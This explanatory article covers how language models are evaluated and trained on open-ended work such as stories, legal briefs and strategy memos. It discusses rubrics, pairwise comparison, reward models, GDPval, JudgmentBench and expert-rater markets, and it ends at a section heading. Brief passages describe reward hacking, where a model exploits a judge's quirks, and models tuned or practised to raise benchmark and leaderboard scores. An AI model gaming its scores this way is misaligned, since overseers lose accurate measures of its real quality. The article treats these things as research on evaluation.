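# Evaluating and training AI on work with no answer key: fiction, legal briefs and strategy documents

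## Work that can be better or worse but not right or wrong

People who build or buy language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to know how good the models' output is. For some tasks, a second program can check it. If the question is how many prime numbers lie below 100, a line of code can compare the model's reply with 25. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a test can check the function on a thousand lists. Developers also use such checks in training, where they let a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI developers use written marking criteria, describes how this method's success in mathematics and programming exposed a gap in open-ended tasks, where no program can determine correctness.

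A task has no answer key if its output can be better or worse but can't be marked right or wrong, either by a program or by comparison with a reference answer. Research papers usually call such tasks "non-verifiable". The word is a little too strong, because a program can often verify parts of the work, though not the part people care about most.

### A story, a brief and a memo

One example is a 500-word short story about a woman who returns a library book forty years late. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, the screenwriter Robin Palmer, who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots to write, says she looks at whether their fiction works structurally, how good the characterisation is and whether the transitions are clunky. An editor might also consider whether the ending follows from what came before. A program can count the words and catch the spelling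 mistakes, but it has no rule for judging the ending, because whether an abrupt last line ruins a story or makes it succeed depends on everything before it.

The second example is a summary-judgment brief. In an American civil case, a party can ask the court to decide without a trial, on the ground that no important fact is in real dispute and the law favours that party. An experienced litigator judges such a brief by whether it leads with the argument most likely to win, whether the evidence supports each fact it calls undisputed, and how it handles unfavourable precedents. Software can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations are accurate. Deciding whether to confront a damaging precedent on page three or leave it for the reply takes judgement, and good litigators may disagree.

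The third is a market-entry memo, which advises a company whether to start selling in a new country. An experienced strategist looks for the two or three assumptions the recommendation depends on, a fair assessment of the alternatives, including staying out, and a discussion of how rivals will respond. A spreadsheet can check the memo's arithmetic, but nobody can check its predictions about rivals until they respond.

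### Why the obvious substitutes fail

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so people have looked for cheaper measures. The oldest are word-level metrics such as BLEU, made for translation, and ROUGE, made for summaries. Both count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. They work tolerably when good answers resemble one another, but two excellent stories about the library book may share almost no phrases. Sentences with opposite meanings can also overlap heavily. "The motion should be granted" and "the motion should be denied" share four of their five words.

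A program can use a checklist to confirm that a story follows instructions, such as being 500 words long, using the first person and including a library, but a dull story can pass as easily as a good one. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, can also include items such as "the ending follows from the character's choices", but someone with taste has to decide whether the story meets them. Chen and colleagues note that criteria with plain yes-or-no answers come naturally for factual accuracy and following instructions. For other qualities, a rubric can list what to look for, but the reader still has to judge.

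The remaining option is to judge the work by its results in the world, but these are an unreliable measure of quality. Sales of fiction depend on the author's name, the cover and the publisher's marketing budget. A hopeless case loses however good the brief is, and strong facts can make up for a poor one. Once a company has entered a market or stayed out, nobody can see what would have happened under the other plan. With enough cases and careful controls, outcomes do provide some information about briefs and strategies, but they arrive months or years too late to help someone choose which of two drafts to send.

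### From an editor's choice to a trained model

So the judgement has to start with people. An expert rater is someone with professional training or experience in the kind of work they judge, whether for an evaluation or for training data. The following simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how an expert's choice changes a model.

Two models, A and B, each write the library story. An editor reads both without knowing which model wrote which, and prefers B's. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs for the same task is better. Other editors do the same for 99 more story prompts, with one editor per prompt and no ties allowed, and the editors prefer B's story in 64 of the 100 comparisons. B's win rate, or share of comparisons won, is 64 per cent, so B ranks above A. When there are twenty models and not every pair has been compared, the organisers need a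 formula to turn the wins and losses into one score per model. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model.

The editors' preferences are enough to show which model writes better, but suppose A's developer wants to improve A. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The developer collects the hundred stories that the editors preferred and trains A to produce text like them. A then learns from finished stories, but nobody judges its own new attempts.

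Giving the model verdicts takes far more judging. Eight drafts for each of 10,000 prompts make 80,000 stories, which would take more than 13,000 hours to read at ten minutes each. So the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for the editors by giving each story a score. During training, the reward model scores both stories in each pair that an editor has judged, and the training procedure adjusts it so that the preferred story tends to get the higher score. Afterwards it might give B's library story 1.8 and A's 0.6. Only the gap between the scores is meaningful. The reward model can now score stories that no editor has seen.

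Another stand-in for a human rater is a model judge, a language model prompted to compare or score outputs. It can be an ordinary chatbot with written instructions and no special training on the editors' choices.

In the last step, A writes eight drafts about a lighthouse keeper's final shift. The reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts A to make drafts like the ones that scored highly more likely. The cycle then repeats with the next prompt. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning, and when the scores derive from people's judgements, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

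### Why training asks more of a judge than measuring

A reward model can be used both to compare how well models write and to train a model to write better, but one that is good enough for comparison may be quite bad for training.

Suppose a judge's score for a story is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. If we compare models A and B by averaging the scores of a hundred stories from each, the typical error in each average is a tenth of the error on a single story, so the comparison is about right. But averaging doesn't remove an error that favours a habit of one model. If the judge gives longer stories higher scores and B tends to write long ones, scoring more stories won't correct the bias towards B.

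Suppose A writes a hundred drafts for one prompt, and training favours the draft with the highest score. Under the same assumptions, half of that draft's score lead over the mean comes, on average, from higher quality and half from the judge's errors in its favour, so training selects for those errors as well as for quality.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because it changes what the model writes. Suppose the editors' favourites often happened to end on a quiet image, such as a lamp going out. The reward model may learn to treat that image as a sign of quality, because it was one in those hundred pairs. A's drafts that end with a lamp going out then score well, training makes them more common, and after some thousands of rounds every story ends that way. The editors never compared such stories with one another, so their judgements don't correct the reward model there. Researchers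 call it reward hacking when a model's score rises in ways that do not improve the work. A judge used for training has to stay accurate on writing unlike anything the experts saw, while training pushes the model toward whatever that judge rewards.

### Where the methods came from

Scientists have used pairwise comparisons for about a century. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment. He supposed that each time a person considers a thing, their impression of it varies somewhat around a typical value. The more often people place one thing above another, the further apart the two typical values must be, so researchers can calculate distances on a scale without asking anyone for a score. Thurstone applied the idea to questions with no answer key, such as which of two crimes is more serious.

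In the 1980s, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique for judging creative work. It treats a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field, judging independently, agree that it is. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. The judges don't know who made each piece. They are given no criteria, so they rely on their own sense of what is creative, and they rate each piece on a numerical scale with at least three levels. Panels range from two to forty judges and average about ten. The organisers then measure how consistent the ratings are, commonly with Cronbach's alpha, for which 1 is perfect consistency. They accept 0.7 or more, and studies often report values between 0.7 and 0.9.

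Those figures describe the reliability of the panel's average rating, and a single judge's ratings are less reliable. When ten judges reach an alpha of 0.8, the typical correlation between any two of them is only about 0.29 (if their ratings vary by similar amounts). The average is more reliable because individual quirks cancel out, so an AI developer who pays for one expert opinion per story gets that expert's quirks as well. Even high agreement is evidence only that experts share a standard, and doesn't prove that the standard is right.

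The technique also requires judges with practical experience in the field, and an experiment on poetry gives a reason. Sawicki and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Lamb and colleagues asked non-experts to rate 90 poems: 30 from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from magazines that pay five to ten dollars a poem, and 30 from an online forum for beginners, chosen because they had received no positive feedback. The judges' ratings of quality correlated negatively with the ranking by venue (−0.33), as did their ratings of skill. Only their ratings of novelty correlated positively with it (0.38). The ranking by venue reflects editors' decisions, so the experiment shows that non-experts disagreed with editors but can't settle who was right. That disagreement is enough reason to hire editors as judges if the goal is a model that writes what good editors would publish.

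When Sawicki and colleagues had two 2024 chatbots judge the same poems, the best ranking by quality correlated at 0.87 with the venues. This is early evidence for model judges, though the chatbots' training text may have included the published poems.

Human-feedback training applied pairwise comparison to machine learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips came closer to the behaviour they wanted. OpenAI applied the method to written summaries in 2020 and to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. For InstructGPT it used about 40 contractors, most of them careful general readers, and the tasks seldom required specialist expertise such as a litigator's.

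### The market for expert raters

That changed as the models improved. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train models for a living, describes an industry worried that chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes work in their fields good. On one project, several hundred people worked on tasks that took hours each. For each task, they wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

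Brokers such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake recruit these people for the AI laboratories. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). About 91 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, and roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which cites an article in The Information.

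Counts of Mercor's experts vary widely. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the company's announcement, puts its network at more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had earlier given Fast Company a figure of just over 100,000, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on pay in the trade. The same article reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day. That is less than a dollar a day each for five million people, so the larger number can hardly describe people with regular work. The Chinese feature's figure of about 30,000 professionals active in a week fits the payouts much better, since at Mercor's average rate they would each be working about nine hours a week.

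Pay for training AI models varies enormously. The highest rates get the headlines, as in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. At the other end, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* collects pay estimates from workers on the platform Outlier, who include unpaid training and meetings in their hours.

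| Work | US dollars an hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Specialist in psychiatry | up to 350 | CBS News |
| Doctors, Mercor's adverts | 110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers, Mercor's adverts | 60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Average across Mercor's AI training jobs | 105 | CBS News |
| Generalist reviewer at Mercor | 50 | CBS News |
| Average AI trainer, industry-wide | 31 | Dagens PS |
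| Outlier workers, unpaid time included | about 4 to 5 | AlgorithmWatch |

Most of these are advertised rates, and the advertised maximum is a poor guide to what a lawyer will earn. An Italian lawyer quoted by Dagens PS said his legal assignments start at around $80.

Raters' working conditions also affect their judgements. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A rater in that position has good reason to skim a thirty-page brief.

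## Setting the tasks and choosing the raters

Before judging begins, the organisers of an evaluation decide which tasks to set, what to compare each output with, how to hide who produced it and who will judge it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work, is a useful example because its makers documented all of these decisions. They named it after gross domestic product because they chose occupations by their weight in the American economy.

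### Which tasks

The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. From each sector they took up to five occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks were digital. That gave them 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, or 1,320 tasks in all. Novelists are not on the list, but lawyers, editors and general managers are, so the test covers legal briefs and something close to strategy memos.

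Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work in response, which the team calls the deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to reserving members' lodgings. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten got through. Reviewers then checked each task at least three times. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that another professional could complete it with the materials supplied. This matters when there is no answer key, because if a request for a brief leaves the client's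 aims unclear, two good lawyers may write for different aims, and the person comparing their briefs ends up judging how each lawyer read the request.

Real chatbot conversations are a cheaper source of tasks. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several replies. Writing the summary first makes the contractor settle on an interpretation before the replies can influence it. Real prompts reflect what people want from a chatbot and how vaguely they sometimes ask for it, but the contractor has to guess what a stranger meant. Privacy is also a problem, because OpenAI admits that the model it uses to filter out personal details misses some. That would rule out using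 the method on a law firm's confidential drafts.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDP isn't a sensible guide to what to test, because most of the early revenue from AI will come from a few fields where very capable models pay for themselves. Their test therefore covers chip design, cybersecurity, law and eight other fields, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent on it, while leading models at the time were matching or beating GDPval's professionals in most comparisons. The two results aren't on the same scale, but someone who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of these models from someone who saw only the other.

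### What to compare against

GDPval compares each model's output with the deliverable of the professional who wrote the task. This helps show whether any model is good enough to use, which ranking the models against one another would not. It may also give the professional a small advantage, because the same person wrote the request and the deliverable and knew which details would matter.

The result of comparing a model with human writers depends heavily on how good those writers are, as fiction shows most clearly. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) contrasts two earlier experiments. Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts compare models' stories with published fiction by professionals, and the models fell far short. Orwig and colleagues compared models with ordinary people writing five-sentence stories,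 and lay raters found no significant difference. A model described as "as good as a human writer" could therefore be one that only matches ordinary people taking an online survey.

### Hiding who wrote what

If graders know which deliverable a model produced, they may judge it by the model's reputation. GDPval's graders were other professionals from the relevant occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. The team removed the models' names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because graders would otherwise have been judging something the model hadn't written.

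Some outputs still revealed which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognises a chatbot's style can favour or punish it without realising it. Organisers could reduce the problem by having an editor put every document into one house format. That would work for a legal brief, because courts already prescribe much of the format, but a short story's style is part of what the rater is supposed to judge.

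### How many readings

For GDPval's main results, each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task for each model. Graders did this for only a public subset of 220 tasks, but that still meant 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model took professionals roughly 2,000 hours, about what one person works in a year.

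Using three attempts and three graders allows for variation in both the model's work and the professionals' judgments. A model that writes a good memo once may write a poor one from the same request the next time, and two GDPval graders agreed with each other about 71 per cent of the time.

Comparing two deliverables side by side also helps because a harsh grader is harsh to both. When raters instead score each piece separately, the organisers have to make sure that harsh raters don't affect some sources more than others. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) did this by dividing its 65 stories, five from each of 12 models and five by people, into five groups of 13, with one story from every source in each group. Each of the ten raters read one whole group, so every rater scored one story from each model, and no model could gain by getting more lenient raters.

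### What GDPval found

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results. Graders rated its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 was more accurate, while Claude did better on layout and appearance. Those models are now more than a year old. In a poster also titled *GDPval*, prepared for a 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the top model won or tied against industry experts roughly 74 per cent of the time.

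OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives even higher figures, with wins or ties of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't state whether people or a model did the grading, so 74 per cent is the safer number to quote for human judgement.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties. Suppose a model is as good as the professionals and graders call 20 per cent of comparisons a tie. The model wins 40 per cent and loses 40 per cent, so it scores 60 per cent on wins plus ties. The poster's "50% parity line" is therefore a little too low. At 74 per cent this hardly matters, because the model must have won more often than it lost unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

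Better models probably explain most of the quick rise from 47.6 to 74 per cent. But OpenAI published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks in 2025, so developers have been able to practise on them. OpenAI also reported that it had successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval.

Presentation affected the verdicts. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the researchers added instructions to check every page as an image and look for errors, the squares disappeared and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Results also varied by file type, with GPT-5 leading on plain text and Claude on every other format. Asking for a market-entry memo as slides rather than as two pages of text may therefore change which model wins.

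A win rate also doesn't measure how badly a model loses. The researchers gave other professionals a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. These raters most often judged the work usable but weaker. They rated about 29 per cent "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3 per cent of all the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. A law firm might reasonably care more about the catastrophic failures than about the win rate.

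### What fully specified tasks leave out

OpenAI acknowledges GDPval's limits. A model gets one attempt and no feedback, and the request tells it almost everything it needs to know. In practice, as OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) points out, a lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right approach. The test leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but seldom write down, such as how a particular judge reacts to long footnotes. It also excludes tasks that require communicating with colleagues or using proprietary software.

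The researchers measured part of the effect by cutting the requests to about 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5's results got worse, mainly because it struggled to infer the missing context. Its results on the full requests had therefore depended partly on the task writer having already worked out those details.

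Some newer tests deliberately leave gaps in the task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has AI systems do tax work from incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one task, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. A grader who saw only her question and the reply might well have passed it. Surge AI brokers expert raters, so it has an interest in showing that models still need experts, but a good accountant would notice the omission.

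### When lay readers and experts disagree

GDPval hired judges from the same occupation as the task. For fiction, the choice of judges is less obvious, and it can reverse the result. Ismayilzada and colleagues gave the same exercise to 60 language models and 60 people recruited through the research website Prolific. The exercise was to write a creative story of up to five sentences that contained three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoided the obvious plot. The researchers removed stories that were much too short or too long, which left 431.

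Three groups rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale without being told who had written them. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, who read all 431 stories. The lay raters were 96 people from Prolific, who rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. The third group was the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Raters | Mean for people's stories | Mean for models' stories | What went with a higher rating |
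|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | Being unlike other stories on the same words; to a lesser degree, surprise and varied phrasing |
| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | A larger number of different words; being like the other stories |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | A larger number of different words; being like the other stories |

The experts rated the stories written by people more than a point above the models' stories, while the lay readers favoured the models' stories by more than a point. An organiser who hired only the experts would therefore have published the opposite conclusion from one who hired only the lay readers.

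The last column comes from a regression that estimates how strongly each measurable feature of a story predicts its rating, with the other features held constant. For the experts, the strongest predictor by far was how much a story's meaning differed from that of the other stories written on the same words. For the lay readers, it was the number of different words in the story, and they rated more unusual stories lower. The models wrote longer, more repetitive stories than people did, with more elaborate sentences. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the people's.

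Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that untrained readers mistake complexity for creativity. That may be right, but part of the gap between experts and lay readers could also come from how many stories they had read. Each expert read 431, whereas a lay reader read about 14 on average. A reader who comes across a phrase like "the heart of a bustling city" for the twentieth time will mark it down, even if they might have enjoyed it the first time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give lay readers all the stories or give experts only a few.

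Either way, the experts noticed repetition across stories. A company whose model writes millions of stories should care a great deal about this, even if a reader who asks for one story about a library book doesn't. The company won't find out about it from raters who each see only a few stories.

The blinding was also weak. The researchers asked the raters to say whether a person or an AI had written each story, and the experts were right 94 per cent of the time. Their low marks for the models' stories may therefore partly reflect a dislike of AI writing as such. But the lay readers guessed correctly 81 per cent of the time and still gave the models' stories higher marks, so recognising AI writing doesn't automatically lead people to mark it down.

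Two graduate students are a small panel, and neither was a professional editor or novelist, but earlier work points in the same direction. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, had English teachers rate stories, and the teachers scored the human-written ones significantly higher than the model-written ones. In a previous study by Karpinska and colleagues, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could not tell the two apart. All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may well have changed since, and the gap could have reversed.

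### Quick votes from a crowd

The most widely quoted rankings of chatbots rely on lay judgement. On LMArena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie before seeing the models' names. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model.

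Voters cast millions of votes without pay, and because new requests arrive all the time, developers can't memorise the test. Unlike a GDPval grader, the voter also wrote the request and knows what they wanted. But while people can pick the better of two limericks in seconds, nobody can compare two thirty-page briefs that quickly, and a voter who tries will go by length, headings and a confident tone.

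LMArena's operators recognised this in 2024 and introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which noticeably changed some models' positions. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. It reached second place, while the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. The votes were presumably sincere. Voters liked the experimental version at a glance, much as the lay readers in the story experiment liked a larger vocabulary.

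### The case for lay readers

Lay readers can judge writing differently from experts without being worse judges. Most novels are written for people who have never attended a writing workshop, and if those people prefer a story with richer vocabulary and a familiar structure, it is hard to call them wrong. Romance and crime readers, for example, often want the conventions that a creative-writing tutor would cross out.

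Experts also bring the tastes of the places that trained them. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) recruited professors, literary agents and students on graduate fiction courses to judge short stories. People from those circles often share teachers, magazines and prizes, and may also share a liking for restraint and open endings. When they agree, they may partly be expressing this shared taste rather than judging the quality of the stories. A literary agent is a useful check on a professor, because agents earn their living by guessing what other people will buy.

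The argument works less well for the other two kinds of document. Lawyers write briefs to persuade judges, so someone who has been a judge or clerked for one is both an expert and the intended audience. A market-entry memo goes to directors who may know little about the country. They can say whether the memo is clear and convincing, but it can convince them and still rest on a bad assumption, so someone who has worked in that market should read it too.

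Even for fiction, a lay panel supports the argument only if its members read as ordinary readers do. People who choose a novel for pleasure spend hours with it and can abandon it. A paid participant who rates fourteen five-sentence stories in one sitting is no better trained than they are and has far less reason to care. To learn what the public enjoys, it would be better to give people whole stories and ask a week later which ones they remember or would recommend.

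### Raters who rush, cheat or sabotage

Organisers have to make sure that the raters, whoever they are, actually do the reading. Formal qualifications are the usual first filter. Google's "super raters", who judged its AI's answers and included writers and teachers, needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Wired reporting summarised by Slashdot. But a degree doesn't guarantee that someone who once did careful work is still doing it, so GDPval's team kept checking. They read the early tasks themselves, promoted people who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer, and continued to sample the tasks those reviewers approved.

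Time limits can undo careful choices of tasks and raters. In May 2023 a contractor for the data company Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a given task, but a verdict reached in twenty minutes would look the same in the data.

A rushed or bored rater can also paste both texts into a chatbot and ask which is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited experts partly for this reason, citing an estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers were using language models for their tasks in 2023. That estimate came from a single summarising task, so it may not hold for other work.

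Paying for specialists hasn't stopped raters from using AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on internal documents and interviews with contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to be fired. Another, who was fired for it, said they had "just needed a little boost". Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

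Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of a rater's work. They look for repeated words, frequent em dashes and suspiciously fast completion. They may not tell the rater what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time. Judging by style will sometimes implicate an honest rater who uses a lot of dashes. Reviewers also need some prose to inspect, since a click shows only how long it took, and this is a practical reason to ask for a written justification with every verdict.

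Raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts do more harm than careless raters, because their errors all lean the same way. If a fifth of the editors who gave model B its 64 per cent win rate in the earlier example had chosen at random, the rate would have fallen to about 61 per cent, and B would still have come out ahead. In the story experiment, the experts rated people's stories 1.25 points higher than the machine stories, while the language models rated the machine stories 1.85 points higher. If about 40 per cent of the "expert" ratings had come from those models, the experts' preference would have disappeared from the average.

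Deliberate sabotage is probably rarer, but Cox found an example. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, to damage the models' training. If one rater in ten always picked the worst answer, B's win rate would fall as far as if one in five chose at random. Organisers can plant a few pairs in which one story is plainly broken, such as by shuffling its paragraphs, and dismiss anyone who prefers it. That catches people who aren't reading and people who always choose the worst. It doesn't catch a saboteur who answers the planted pairs correctly and lies only about close calls, because those answers look the same as an expert's with unusual taste.

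## Asking the experts: comparisons or rubrics

The organisers of a test can show a rater two outputs and ask which is better, as in GDPval, or show one output and have the rater award points for each item in a rubric. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, uses rubrics in its test of legal work. Organisers seldom explain why they chose one method over the other, although the choice affects the cost of judging and can change the result.

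### One memo judged both ways

In an invented case, the owner of a bakery has paid her rent late, and her landlord has emailed to tell her that the lease is over. She asks a lawyer whether he can do that. Memo A reads in full:

> Your landlord can't end the lease over this. Under clause 14 he may do so only if the rent is still unpaid ten days after he gives written notice, and under clause 22 he has to send that notice by registered post. He emailed it on 3 March, so it was invalid. Even if it had been valid, you paid in time, on 12 March. I recommend paying April's rent on the due date and forwarding me anything else he sends.

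Memo B gives the same answer at the end of three pages, after summarising the lease and discussing whether a court might accept an email as written notice. It also gives the rent due date as the fifth of the month instead of the first.

A property lawyer compares the two, picks A and explains why: "The client gets her answer in the first sentence, with two independent grounds for it. B is more thorough, but the point about emails hardly matters, because she paid within the ten days anyway."

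Another lawyer scores each memo on a rubric of five criteria and a deduction:

| Criterion | Points available | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether the landlord can end the lease | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Applies the ten-day period in clause 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Points out that notice must go by registered post | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Considers whether a court might accept the email | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells the client what to do next | 1 | 1 | 1 |
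| Deduction for each factual error | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 8 |

A and B get the same score on the rubric. The lawyer prefers A mainly because it puts the answer first, but A earns no points for that because the rubric's author didn't think of it. The author also had to fix the weights in advance, so B loses as many points for a harmless slip about a date as A does for ignoring a legal issue.

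But A's drafter can see from the rubric exactly what to add. Without the written reason, the comparison would have recorded only that A was preferred, even if both memos had been hopeless.

### What each method costs and loses

The case for comparisons goes back to Thurstone, who observed that people can compare two things more reliably than they can score either one. A lawyer may not know whether a memo deserves six or seven out of ten and still be sure it's better than another. But a comparison doesn't record how much better one memo is than the other, a limitation GDPval's win rates share.

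Most of the work in using a rubric comes at the start. An expert has to write criteria for each task, and another expert should check them. The organisers can then score next year's model without anyone rereading this year's outputs, whereas comparisons would require judging the new model's outputs against old ones.

A rubric also leaves a record that someone else can check, but the marks may not reflect a separate judgment of each criterion. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for individual criteria. A lawyer who likes memo A may give it full marks for its advice on what to do next without thinking hard about that advice.

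### An experiment with 51 lawyers

JudgmentBench tests the two methods against each other. Yang and colleagues published it in May 2026 and have since revised it. They are from Stanford University, Harvey and Snorkel AI, a company that recruits experts to produce training and test data.

To test which method is more accurate, the researchers needed to know which outputs were better. Legal work has no answer key, so they produced outputs that were meant to differ in quality. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's test, 14 from litigation and 16 from transactional work, such as drafting counter-arguments to a summary-judgment brief or rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. Its instructions were the same each time except for a setting that told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness,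 clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions of each task at each level, and a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience confirmed that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work.

The 51 raters were practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three on Harvey's rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The methods alternated from task to task, so nobody judged the same task both ways. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours.

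| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task, used them to rank the three levels and compared that ranking with the intended order. A task scores 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is backwards. Random orders would average 0. The pooled comparisons therefore got most tasks exactly right, while the pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

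The second row of the table, in which a rubric tie counts as half, shows how accurate a single judgement was. Comparisons still did better, but 66.9 per cent is much less impressive than 0.908. The two figures are consistent because pooling judgements cancels out individual errors. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent lawyers each have a 67 per cent chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93 per cent of the time. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), the lead author, Russell Yang, pointed out that even judges who were right only 51 per cent of the time would reach a perfect rank correlation if there were enough of them. For a firm that plans to ask one partner which of two briefs is better, 66.9 per cent is the relevant figure.

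Pooling rubric scores helps only if the average score rises with quality, and here it hardly did. The average was higher for "excellent" outputs than for "intermediate" ones on 57 per cent of tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The lawyers also often disagreed with one another. Each lawyer's verdict matched the majority verdict of the others on the same task and pair of levels 66.2 per cent of the time. Any two lawyers agreed in 55.3 per cent of cases, about what we would expect if each independently had a two-in-three chance of favouring the higher level. However, they usually saw different versions of the outputs, so these figures measure agreement about the levels, whereas GDPval's 71 per cent was for graders who saw the same deliverables.

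### Why the rubrics tied so often

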